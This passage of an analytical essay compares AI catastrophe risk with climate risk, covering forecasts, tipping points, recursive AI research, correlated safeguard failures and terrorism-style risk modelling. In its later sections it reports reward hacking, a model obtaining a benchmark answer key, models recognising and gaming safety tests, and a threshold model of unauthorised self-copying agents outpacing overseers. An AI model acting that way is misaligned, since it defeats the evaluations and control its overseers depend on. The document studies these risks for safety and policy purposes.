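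The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, though the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, an error that large shifts any projected date by only about four months. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The relationship between task length and difficulty looks steadier above half an hour, so this finding casts more doubt on the early part of the trend than on the recent part.

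A more serious problem is that the tasks may not resemble real work. METR's original tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them. The November update added some that need judgement, such as designing an AI evaluation that METR itself could use. According to Faisal, none of the models' designs was good enough. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with data on the work that staff at OpenAI and Google give their models. At 80% reliability, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's real figure and 41 times Google's.

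A constant gap of that size would mean a delay of about a year and a half at the current doubling time, which is not very reassuring. But Naam also finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal figure rose much more slowly from June to October than the chart would predict. If that continues, the chart is wrong about the speed as well as the level and can't be used to predict dates, but four months of data from one company aren't enough to show whether it will.

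### Two expert views of the date

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates, but for a demanding milestone. In April and May, the institute asked a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. It defined this as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

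The median expert gave an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100 and, assuming it does, a median date of 2050. The median superforecaster said 2047. People often quote these dates without that assumption. Combining the experts' two medians, to account for the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, gives even odds by the late 2050s. The spread is also wide, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, again assuming it happens.

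Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined the board of its foundation, warned in Toronto in November of a high risk of AI takeover within three years (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Under the definition in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), a takeover means that AI systems pursue their own goals and are in charge on Earth, and a person would be as powerless to stop them as to stop the US military. If development continues as fast as possible, Christiano puts the three-year risk at "something like a coin flip".

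A week later Christiano put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers race ahead without precautions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also gave a one-in-three chance, without a slowdown, of superintelligence that could overthrow the government within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). These are one expert's judgements, which he offered as a private citizen. He concedes that few people share the view that developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they have better security.

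Christiano and the panel differ partly because they use different definitions. An AI system could seize power without outperforming 90% of accountants, and a system that met the panel's definition might be safe. But they also clearly disagree about speed, because a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year is inconsistent with a 25% chance of the panel's milestone by 2039.

The panel answered before the results of the past six months that alarm Christiano, and its short-range forecasts already looked too slow. The median expert expected the best 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but an early version of Claude Mythos reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The same experts did not expect eight hours until 2030. At METR's doubling time since 2023, it would take six months from the 3.1-hour result. This is some reason to move the panel's dates earlier,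 though doing well on software tasks is much easier than outperforming professionals in every occupation. It still seems unwise to plan around a date as late as 2050, or to treat three years as the most likely case.

### Learning between one model and the next

Weitzman observed that a slow catastrophe leaves more room to learn and correct course, but he weighed this against the climate's inertia. The effect of cutting emissions is also hard to detect at first. If the whole world halved its emissions tomorrow, it would avoid about 0.01 °C of warming a year. Natural year-to-year variation is around 0.1 °C, so the benefit would take about ten years to match it.

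AI developers get feedback much sooner. METR needs at least one to two weeks to run its time-horizon evaluation, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At that pace, a developer has about 14 chances in three years to release a model, see what goes wrong and change the next one. A legislature that takes four years to pass and apply a law has no such chance in that period. Short timelines therefore mainly reduce the number of corrections governments can make, and governments are the ones that could bind every developer.

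Even 14 rounds may be less informative than they seem. Evaluators fall behind. On a page last updated in May, METR listed three recent models it had not yet measured and warned that its scores above 16 hours were unreliable. The rounds would also get shorter if AI systems took over more of the research. A correction is useful only if what developers learn from one model still holds for the next, more capable one.

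### Slow versions of AI catastrophe

Some researchers think a sudden takeover is too narrow a picture of AI catastrophe. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive AI risk, where a very powerful system causes a catastrophe abruptly, from accumulative risk, where many smaller harms build up. In the accumulative case, manipulation, surveillance, insecure software and economic disruption gradually weaken a society until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived.

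The risk of collapse can grow greatly before anyone sees a disaster. Suppose a severe shock comes once a decade on average, and a healthy society fails to recover from 1% of them. Its yearly chance of collapse is 0.1%. If accumulated damage raises the failure rate to 20%, the yearly chance rises to 2%, but most years would still look normal. These numbers are invented, but they show why having avoided collapse so far would be poor evidence of safety.

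*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slow loss of control that requires no AI system to plot against anyone. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people's participation. A government needs its citizens' taxes and its soldiers' obedience, and a company needs workers and customers. As AI replaces people in these roles, each institution has less reason to respond to what people want. People could try to use one institution to restrain another, for example by voting for laws that protect workers. But by then the government may depend more on AI companies' taxes than on voters' taxes.

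The closest counterpart in AI to the accumulation of CO2 is growing dependence on AI. A company that replaces its junior staff with AI saves money this year, but in ten years it has no experienced staff to go back to. Each step looks reasonable to whoever takes it, and anyone who refuses loses ground to competitors. The argument for acting early then rests on the same premise as it does for climate change, that the problem gets harder to reverse as it builds up, and no longer depends on a deadline.

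One objection to the idea of a slow AI catastrophe is that people would have time to resist it. Voters notice unemployment more readily than CO2, and they can act while they still have the power to. Nobody has measured society's dependence on AI or shown at what level it becomes irreversible, so the case for this risk is much less developed than the case for harm from carbon emissions. A slow AI catastrophe would also revive the dispute over discounting. A loss 50 years away counts for about seven times as much at Stern's discount rate as at Nordhaus's.

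### Acting early

If a government starts building an institution today and the work takes ten years, the institution will be ready in 2036. It would have at least an 80% chance of being in time for the milestone on the panel's forecasts, but an even chance of being years too late on Christiano's estimate for development at full speed. The sixth round of IPCC reports took from 2015 to 2023, so an expert assessment of AI on that schedule could be out of date before governments received it.

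Short timelines make early action more urgent, but they also change which measures are suitable. On climate, governments could begin with a weak framework convention in 1992 and strengthen it over decades. If Christiano is even roughly right, the first AI measures have to work almost as soon as governments adopt them. That favours outside evaluators with access to unreleased models, or a legal power to delay a release, over a new international body. Christiano thinks that even securing their systems against theft would take developers at least several months and possibly up to a year, which is a third of the period in the warning.

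## Tipping points in the climate and abrupt changes in AI

Climate scientists use the term "tipping point" for a threshold beyond which a system that had barely changed keeps changing by itself. Such changes are harder for a government to plan for than a harm that grows steadily, even a fast one. Some AI researchers also expect sudden changes and describe them in similar terms, but the mechanisms they have in mind differ a good deal from one another.

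### How a system tips

*Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues, 2022) defines a tipping point as a level of warming beyond which change in part of the climate perpetuates itself. The cause is usually a positive feedback, in which a change produces more of the same change. For example, as the Greenland ice sheet melts, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster. Most feedbacks amplify a change by only a limited amount. The change perpetuates itself when each trip around the loop adds at least as much change as the last. Arctic summer sea ice does not meet that condition. Open water absorbs more sunlight than ice, which speeds up the melting, but the loss would stop if the warming stopped.

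A short equation captures the mechanism:

d*x*/d*t* = *x* − *x*³ − *F*

Here *x* is the state of the system, such as the strength of an ocean current, and *F* is the forcing, an outside push such as meltwater. The left side is the rate at which *x* changes. Without forcing, the system can rest at 1 (a strong current) or at −1 (a collapsed one). It can also balance at 0, but any small disturbance sends it towards one of the resting states. As *F* rises, the strong state and the balance point move towards each other. They meet at *F* ≈ 0.385 and disappear, leaving only the collapsed state. The system then moves into that state even if *F* rises no further.

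| Forcing *F* | Strong state | Smallest sudden push that tips the system | Time for half of a small shock to fade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 3.7 |

At *F* = 0.38, just short of the threshold, the current still has 63% of its original strength but takes ten times as long to recover from a small shock. Researchers call this slower recovery critical slowing down. The recovery rate is 3*x*² − 1, which falls to zero as the strong state meets the hilltop.

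Weather constantly disturbs real oceans and ice sheets. When the disturbances fade slowly, they accumulate, so the system swings more widely (its variance rises) and each month looks more like the month before (its autocorrelation rises). For small shocks, variance is inversely proportional to the recovery rate, so in this example the variance grows about tenfold between *F* = 0 and *F* = 0.38. So in principle, scientists can detect that a tipping point is approaching without knowing where it is.

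### Estimated thresholds

Armstrong McKay and colleagues reviewed observations, models and evidence from past climates, and shortlisted 16 parts of the climate that could tip. The table lists four of them, with ranges in brackets. The last column comes from Global Tipping Points' *Earth System Tipping Point Risks*, part of a 2025 international report.

| Part of the climate | Warming threshold, Armstrong McKay and colleagues | Time to unfold, in years | Warming threshold, Global Tipping Points |
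|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical coral reefs | 1.5 °C (1–2) | about 10 | 1.2 °C |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5 °C (0.8–3) | 10,000 (1,000–15,000) | about 1.5 °C |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5 °C (1–3) | 2,000 (500–13,000) | about 1.5 °C |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4 °C (1.4–8) | 50 (15–300) | about 2 °C |

Climate tipping can be fast or slow. A coral reef can die within a decade, while the Greenland ice sheet would take at least a thousand years to melt, and longer if warming only just exceeded its threshold. Slow systems can also survive a temporary overshoot, so the ice sheets might remain if the world passes 1.5 °C of warming and then cools again. Reefs die too quickly to have this leeway, and Global Tipping Points (2025) finds that they are already crossing their threshold, with warming at 1.4 °C.

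The estimates for the Atlantic circulation (AMOC) are the least settled. This system of currents carries warm, salty water north, where it cools, becomes denser and sinks. The sinking keeps the current going, but rain and meltwater dilute the salt that helps the water sink. A collapse could cool the North Atlantic region by 4 to 10 °C. The central estimate of its threshold halved between the 2022 and 2025 assessments, and Global Tipping Points still calls the likelihood of tipping uncertain.

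### A disputed warning

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, used critical slowing down to estimate when the AMOC would collapse. Continuous measurements of the AMOC began only in 2004, so they used sea-surface temperatures south of Greenland from 1870 to 2020 as a stand-in and subtracted twice the global average to remove the general warming. The variance and autocorrelation both rose above their natural range around 1970. Assuming that the forcing grows linearly, they fitted an equation much like the one above and estimated that the AMOC would tip in 2065, with a 95% interval from 2037 to 2109. When they subtracted the global average only once, the estimate was 2123.

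*Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components* (Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to 10,000 artificial records from a system that cannot tip. The method gave a collapse date every time, because it assumes that a collapse is coming. With other temperature records and AMOC proxies, the dates ranged from the 2000s to beyond 4700. Part of the rise in variance in the original record is also an artefact of how its compilers filled gaps in the early measurements.

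Even critics such as Ben-Yami and colleagues consider the slowing much stronger evidence than any predicted tipping date, and an earlier analysis that allowed for errors in the data still found that the AMOC had become less stable. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) found a loss of stability in the same part of the Atlantic in both observations and climate models. The models matched the observed signal only at warming beyond the Paris Agreement's goal, which suggests that they make the AMOC too stable. In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) tracked how much fresh water the current moves across the Atlantic's southern boundary, instead of a statistical signal, and also concluded that the AMOC is heading for a tipping point.

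However, *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* notes that recent work has found new mechanisms that should stabilise the current. None of the models in the IPCC's 2021 assessment showed an abrupt collapse this century, although the IPCC had become less confident in that finding. A loss of stability looks likely, but nobody can say whether or when a collapse will follow.

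Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, doubts that the warning signals would come in time even if the theory were right. They work only while a system stays close to its resting state, and greenhouse gases are changing faster than the deep ocean can adjust. In a simulated example with fast forcing, variance did not clearly rise until long after the system had crossed the threshold. Some systems can also tip because the forcing changes too quickly, even though the same change made slowly would be harmless. Slowing alone also does not show whether a collapse will be total or partial. Scientists need a realistic model of the system to determine that, but the signals were appealing because they seemed to make such a model unnecessary.

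Lohmann points out that forecasters of earthquakes and market crashes can test their methods on past events, while nobody has observed humans pushing a major part of the climate past a tipping point. Researchers studying AI catastrophe also have no past cases on which to test their forecasts, and they lack the kind of physics that climate researchers can rely on.

### Sudden abilities

Language models get steadily better at predicting text as developers add data and computing power, but particular abilities can seem to appear suddenly. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) compares this to water freezing at a certain temperature. Jason Wei and colleagues collected many examples in 2022 and called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. For example, small versions of GPT-3 got almost no three-digit sums right, and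 scores started to climb only at about 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring creates the jump. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right 50% of the time scores 0.1%. At 80% per token it scores 11%, at 90% it scores 35% and at 99% it scores 90%. The underlying skill improves smoothly, while the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When they gave GPT-3's arithmetic partial credit for nearly correct answers, most of the suddenness disappeared. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

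This explains the graphs well, but it is less reassuring about harm. Many dangerous projects are also all-or-nothing, so the danger can jump even when skill improves gradually. If making a weapon takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it, an adviser who is right 90% of the time at each step succeeds in 12% of attempts, and one who is right 98% of the time succeeds in 67%.

Later work suggests that scoring does not explain every abrupt change. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on some tests models do no better than guessing until their pretraining loss falls below a certain value. This held across model sizes and even when the scoring gave partial credit. Charlie Snell and colleagues showed in the same year that extra training on a task brings out the ability in models that would otherwise be too weak to show it. In some cases this let them predict whether models trained with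 up to four times as much computing power would have the ability. Kolt and colleagues estimated that training compute grew four to five times a year from 2010 to 2024, so at that rate the method gives less than a year's notice. It also works only if somebody has thought of the ability beforehand.

Sudden abilities thus have a plausible state variable, pretraining loss, and a partial warning signal, but no feedback that would sustain the change. A model that learns to design viruses does not keep improving by itself once training stops, so it has not passed a tipping point by Armstrong McKay and colleagues' definition. A developer that notices the new ability in time can still withhold the model.

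### AI that speeds up AI research

Better AI systems can do more of the work of AI research, which produces still better systems. Economists describe the strength of this feedback with *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Software efficiency is how much AI work a developer gets from the same chips.

If AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed, each doubling of total research takes twice as much work as the one before, but the AI workforce is 2<sup>*r*</sup> times as productive. Each doubling therefore takes 2/2<sup>*r*</sup> times as long as the last. If *r* is above 1, the doublings get quicker and progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, they get slower, and the feedback adds to progress without running away, as it does in Arctic summer sea ice. The threshold at *r* = 1 is the condition that Armstrong McKay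 and colleagues give for a runaway feedback in the climate.

If the first doubling takes a year and *r* is 1.2, the next two take 10.4 and 9.1 months. If *r* is 0.8, they take 13.8 and 15.8 months. After one year, efficiency has grown 2.3-fold in the fast case and 1.7-fold in the slow case, a difference that would be hard to detect with today's measurements. After just under four years, it has grown about 64-fold in the fast case and 6-fold in the slow case.

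Nobody knows whether *r* is above or below 1. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought gave a median estimate of about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The value should eventually fall as researchers use up the easier improvements, which would end any runaway acceleration.

The main objection is that research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. If running experiments takes up half the time of a project, infinitely fast researchers would only double its speed. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested this in 2025 with data from four leading developers. In one version of their analysis, research labour could readily replace computing power, which would allow a runaway. When they assumed instead that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, labour could not readily replace computing power. Four companies are too few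 to settle the question, and the answer depends on an assumption about experiments that outsiders cannot check.

TasteVal (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) addresses this objection by measuring how well AI systems choose experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Claude was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. In the example where experiments take half the time, that gain would raise the greatest possible speedup from 2 to 4.6.

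That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but it can't keep doubling indefinitely, because even someone who chose experiments perfectly would still have to run some. TasteVal also doesn't measure *r*. Its results suggest that computing is less of a bottleneck than critics assumed, but its tasks may be easier than finding the next improvement to a frontier model.

Of the AI candidates, the use of AI to speed up AI research most resembles a climate tipping point. It has a state variable that researchers can roughly estimate and a feedback with a known runaway condition. Critical slowing down would not give a warning, though, because AI progress has no resting state to recover to. The signs to look for would be shorter doubling times and a growing share of research done by AI, but much of that evidence is inside the AI companies. Anthropic's proposal to track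 how much AI speeds up its own research would help if other developers published the same figures.

### A threshold in the balance of control

Loss of control may also have a threshold. Suppose some AI agents are running without permission. Every 100 of them make 10 new copies a month, and overseers can find and delete 50 copies a month. The threshold is then 500 copies, where the agents make as many copies as the overseers delete. An outbreak of 400 gains 40 copies and loses 50 in the first month, so it shrinks and eventually dies out. An outbreak of 600 gains 60 and loses 50, so it grows, and it grows faster each month. If better AI doubles the copying rate, the threshold drops to 250, and the overseers can no longer contain an outbreak of 400.

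These numbers are invented, but the example has the main features of a tipping point, including a warning signal. As the copying rate rises, an outbreak of a given size takes longer to clear, just as an ocean current recovers more slowly near its threshold. Overseers could in principle watch for this slowdown if they can count the copies.

Nobody has agreed on what to count when measuring control over AI. Control could depend on the number of copies, money, access to computers, or the share of decisions that people still check. Feedbacks are easy to imagine. For example, Kolt and colleagues mention that developers increasingly use AI models to evaluate the safety of other models, so a flaw that one model misses could end up in its successors. They cite an experiment in which models that produced insecure code also gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. A narrow fault can therefore spread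 within one model, but the experiment does not measure how close anyone is to losing control of it.

The speed of change, which Lohmann raises, may matter more here than any fixed level of capability. People who could learn to supervise a certain kind of system over five years might fail if it arrived in one. In that case, no capability limit would ensure safety by itself, and governments would also need to slow the pace of change.

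### Catastrophe as a threshold crossing

In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) tries to combine such ideas in one mathematical model. A control parameter *α* varies at random. The AI system stays in a safe state and causes no loss while *α* is below a critical threshold, but jumps to a dangerous state and causes a large loss when *α* rises above it. Perrier proves that, in this model, the chance of an extreme loss is almost the same as the chance that *α* crosses the threshold. Regulators could therefore limit catastrophic risk by keeping *α* well below the threshold, without estimating the damage.

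The theorem follows from its assumptions, chiefly that the loss becomes enormous immediately beyond the threshold. But Perrier's own example does not satisfy them. It uses the energy function *x*³ − *αx*, whose low points are the states in which the system can rest. When *α* is negative, the function has no low points, so the system has no safe state. When *α* is positive, the system rests at √(*α*/3), which grows continuously from zero. If the loss is the square of that state, it equals *α*/3, so crossing the threshold slightly does little harm.

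This undermines the paper's claim about fat tails. In the example, a loss above *y* occurs only when *α* exceeds 3*y*, so extreme losses are exactly as common as extreme values of *α*. If *α* follows a bell curve, catastrophes are extremely rare. Losses are fat-tailed only if *α* is, and the model gives no reason to think it is. Perrier suggests that *α* could stand for training compute, agency or the strength of attacks on a system, but doesn't settle on one and uses no data.

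If crossing a threshold does cause a jump to ruin, the chance of ruin is still the chance of crossing it. That is a reason to look for the parameter, but supporters of the insurance argument can't cite the paper as evidence that AI risk has a fat tail.

### The 1.5 °C cliff

The history of the 1.5 °C target suggests some caution about announcing thresholds at all. In *Notes from the other existential risk*, a climate campaigner recalls that the target "turned into a cliff edge in a lot of people's heads". Climate science never supported that view. Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimate thresholds from 1.5 °C for reefs to 7.5 °C for the main East Antarctic ice sheet, each with a wide range. After 2024 exceeded 1.5 °C, campaigners had to explain that the world had not already lost, and switched to saying that every fraction of a degree matters.

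The essay describes the same habit in debates about when artificial general intelligence will arrive and which test will detect it, and suggests looking for preparations that would be useful in any scenario. The worry applies to numerical limits too. If a model reaches the log-perplexity at which Pachocki expects transformative abilities and nothing dramatic happens, people may conclude that the whole concern was mistaken, even though one failed threshold forecast is little evidence about the others. Still, a round number gave campaigners something to hold governments to, and "every fraction matters" is harder to put in a treaty. Developers could keep that advantage by presenting a limit as a point to stop and check, as OpenAI did, and by saying plainly that they do not know where the danger begins.

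### Paying for safety when the threshold is unknown

If everyone knew that a climate threshold lay at 2.5 °C, then keeping warming at 1.5 °C rather than 1.6 °C would do nothing to avoid it. Suppose instead that the threshold could lie anywhere between 1 and 3 °C with equal probability, and that crossing it would cause a loss of 1,000 units. Each tenth of a degree of warming in that range then adds a 5% chance of crossing, or an expected loss of 50, so avoiding even that much warming reduces the expected loss. The insurance argument therefore requires only a rough range for the threshold and a reason to believe that it exists, not its exact location.

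Climate scientists can supply both of these for ice sheets and reefs. For AI, the feedback in research comes closest, since an *r* above 1 is plausible and current estimates fall on both sides of 1. The argument from sudden abilities is narrower, and supports testing each new model carefully more than halting progress at a particular level. The argument from a balance of control still rests mostly on analogy.

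The possibility of abrupt change strengthens the argument for early action more, because warnings may arrive late. Kolt and colleagues compare AI to a pandemic, in which a lockdown does the most good before anyone knows how bad the disease is. In the AI research example, waiting for clear evidence that *r* exceeds 1 means waiting through the slowest doublings and acting during the faster ones. A government that wants to be able to intervene would need legal powers and inspectors before the evidence is clear.

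Unknown thresholds, however, make agreement harder. In 2012, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg ran an experiment in which members of ten-person groups could each contribute money to keep their group from crossing a costly threshold. When the players knew exactly where the threshold was, most groups contributed enough. When they knew only a range, contributions fell and the groups nearly always crossed it, because nobody could tell whether their own contribution would make the difference. Uncertainty about the size of the loss had much less effect. The common-limit argument is therefore also weaker for AI than for climate, since AI negotiators do not have even a range.

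## Hazards that do not react and systems that may work against safeguards

Floods and storms come just as often whether or not people have prepared for them, and insurers rely on this when they estimate losses. Nobody knows exactly where the climate's thresholds lie, but building a sea wall doesn't move them. Terrorists, however, do react to preparations, and advanced AI systems might too.

### How insurers model a flood

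A catastrophe model has three inputs. In a flood model, hazard is how often a flood of each size occurs, exposure is the value of the property in its path, and vulnerability is the share of that value the flood would destroy. Hydrologists can estimate the hazard from river records, surveyors can count the houses, and engineers can study the damage from past floods, all without each other's results. The model multiplies the three numbers for each size of flood and adds up the products.

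Suppose a town has 1,000 houses worth $300,000 each. A moderate flood has a 5% chance of happening in any year, reaches 200 houses and destroys 10% of their value, so the average annual loss from moderate floods is 0.05 × $60 million × 0.1 = $300,000. A severe flood has a 1% chance, reaches every house and destroys 40% of their value, which adds 0.01 × $300 million × 0.4 = $1.2 million. The total expected loss is $1.5 million a year, or $1,500 per house. A dike that stopped only moderate floods would save $300,000 a year, which the town can compare with the cost of building it.

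The multiplication works because the river's behaviour doesn't depend on the town's weaknesses. Water will run through a gap in a dike, but the river is no more likely to rise on a night when somebody leaves the floodgate open. The separation isn't perfect, but modellers can adjust when people build more houses behind a new dike, which raises exposure, and when climate change makes old records a poorer guide to the hazard.

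### When an opponent watches the defence

After the September 2001 attacks, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used a similar formula for terrorism, in which risk equals threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the chance of an attack, and vulnerability is the chance that it succeeds. The risk analyst Cox (2008) objected in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that the formula leaves out correlations between its terms.

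Suppose a warehouse has no guard on one night in ten, and burglars come on one night in a hundred. Multiplying these rates gives one successful burglary every 1,000 nights. But if the burglars watch the building and come only when the guard is away, they succeed every time, so there is one every 100 nights. Both rates were correct, but multiplying them underestimated the number of successful burglaries by a factor of ten.

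Publishing an estimate can also change the risk of an attack, whereas an earthquake forecast has no effect on the earthquake. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine that experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who sees the ranking avoids the top two, because the defenders will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they would probably fail. The attacker therefore chooses the middle one, and the attacks that the experts thought most likely never happen.

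Keeping the estimate secret doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker may learn something the defender doesn't know. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attack has a 30% chance of success at port A and a 60% chance at port B. A successful attack kills a million people at an undefended port and 100,000 at a heavily defended one. If the government splits its budget between the ports, a successful attack on either kills 200,000. The table gives the expected deaths.

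| Defence | Attacker knows only the odds | Attacker can find out whether an attack on B would work |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy at B, none at A | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Light at both | 120,000 | 144,000 |

An attacker who knows only the odds will choose target B, so the government should concentrate its defences there. If the attacker can investigate B first and switch to target A when B looks hopeless, splitting the budget is better. The government's own probabilities are the same in both cases, so it can't use them alone to decide how to divide the budget.

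Past success rates can also mislead defenders. In Brown and Cox's invented records, type B attacks worked better than type A for both elite and less skilled attackers. Elite attackers succeeded 91% of the time with B and 50% with A, and the others 10% with B and 5% with A. Yet 46% of all type A attacks succeeded and only 11% of type B, because elite attackers had carried out most of the type A attacks and less skilled ones nearly all of type B. Defenders who relied on these overall rates would strengthen their defences against A, which would push attackers towards the method that works better.

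The US National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) criticized DHS's first bioterrorism assessment on similar grounds. It found mathematical mistakes, models more detailed than the data could support, and basic problems in how the assessment treated terrorists. The DHS assessment covered 28 biological agents and used experts' probabilities for each choice a terrorist might make, as if those choices were equipment failures. In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), five members of the review committee argue that multiplying many small probabilities makes every scenario look negligible. They think the method would have dismissed the September 2001 attacks.

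That argument goes too far, because an analyst can add up thousands of unlikely scenarios and get a large total. The method's more serious fault is that it spreads the probability over choices a terrorist would reject. Suppose an attack would succeed 10% of the time at 99 targets and 90% of the time at one other. The average chance of success is 10.8% if every target is equally likely to be attacked, but 90% if the attacker finds the weak one.

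Cox and the committee recommend modelling what would serve attackers best instead of guessing what they will do. The defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then picks the defence for which that response does the least harm. DHS said it would adopt all recommendations that were credible, substantiated and practical.

### Three safeguards with one weakness

AI developers usually combine several safeguards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, says this makes systems more robust. For example, a developer might train a model to refuse harmful requests, filter its outputs and have another model monitor its actions. If each safeguard fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, all three fail together in one in a million cases (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01).

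But if a single cause defeats all three, they could fail together once in a hundred cases. The actual rate could be anywhere between the two figures, and even a small overlap in the causes of failure raises it considerably.

| Share of each safeguard's failures that come from a common cause | All three fail about once in |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 cases |
| 1% | 10,000 cases |
| 10% | 1,000 cases |
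| All | 100 cases |

Natural hazards can also defeat several safeguards at once. The 2011 tsunami at Fukushima flooded most of the nuclear plant's backup generators. Engineers can find and fix such shared weaknesses, and the sea does not adapt to their fixes. In AI, the model, the filter and the monitor may all come from the same company and share training data, so a blind spot in one could easily appear in the others. An opponent that can search for that blind spot makes a joint failure much more likely than it would be by chance.

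### People who use AI to attack

Terrorism analysis applies directly when somebody uses AI to attack others, because the opponent is still a person. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that criminals and state-linked groups actively use AI in cyberattacks. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. AI therefore makes it easier to search a hundred targets for the weak one.

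Attackers can also make repeated attempts with little effort. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks in OpenAI's automated test, up from 96.23%. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would have fallen from 98% to 19%. Over 1,000 attempts, it would still be 88% for Astra. Other safeguards would lower these figures, but attackers who learned from each failure would raise them. For a different kind of attack, OpenAI measures how well the model resists as the number of attempts allowed grows, which is the right way to test against a persistent attacker.

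Defenders may be able to deter human attackers, an advantage they lack against floods. Brown and Cox point out that people may not attack if the defences look good enough. Fear of prison may also deter them.

### Systems that pursue unintended goals

An AI system can find a gap in a safeguard without being hostile. Kaplan warned that a mistake in the scoring during reinforcement learning can be enough. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to attempt a programming task. The scoring is accurate for 999 of them, which earn up to 95 points, but the other exploits a mistake in the scoring and earns 100 without doing the job. A system that tries ten of them at random has a 1% chance of finding the mistake, while one that can try them all will find it, and training that rewards the highest score will then reinforce that method.

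Optimization therefore has much the same effect as the burglars who watch for the guard. It makes a rare error likely by selecting for it, and does so more reliably as the system becomes more capable. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a case from BrowseComp, which tests how well a model can find obscure information on the web. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognized the test and obtained the answer key instead of finding the information.

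Exploiting a flawed test is far less serious than seizing power. But if a very capable system did work against the people overseeing it, Cox's method would be hard to use, because developers would have to predict the best response of a system whose goal they did not choose and might not know. Terrorists, by contrast, often announce their aims.

### Whether models recognize tests

Developers would normally test for unintended goals, which assumes that a model behaves in tests as it would elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than before. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 models. They showed each model records of tests and of real use, 746 in all, and asked whether each record came from a test.

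The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition would give 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest closed model from each company did best. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

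Li and colleagues measured what models can do when asked, which doesn't show that models think about tests unprompted or act differently in them. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to check whether awareness of a test had influenced a concrete choice. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that this happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic's report on the model gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect, which makes the 43% hard to interpret.

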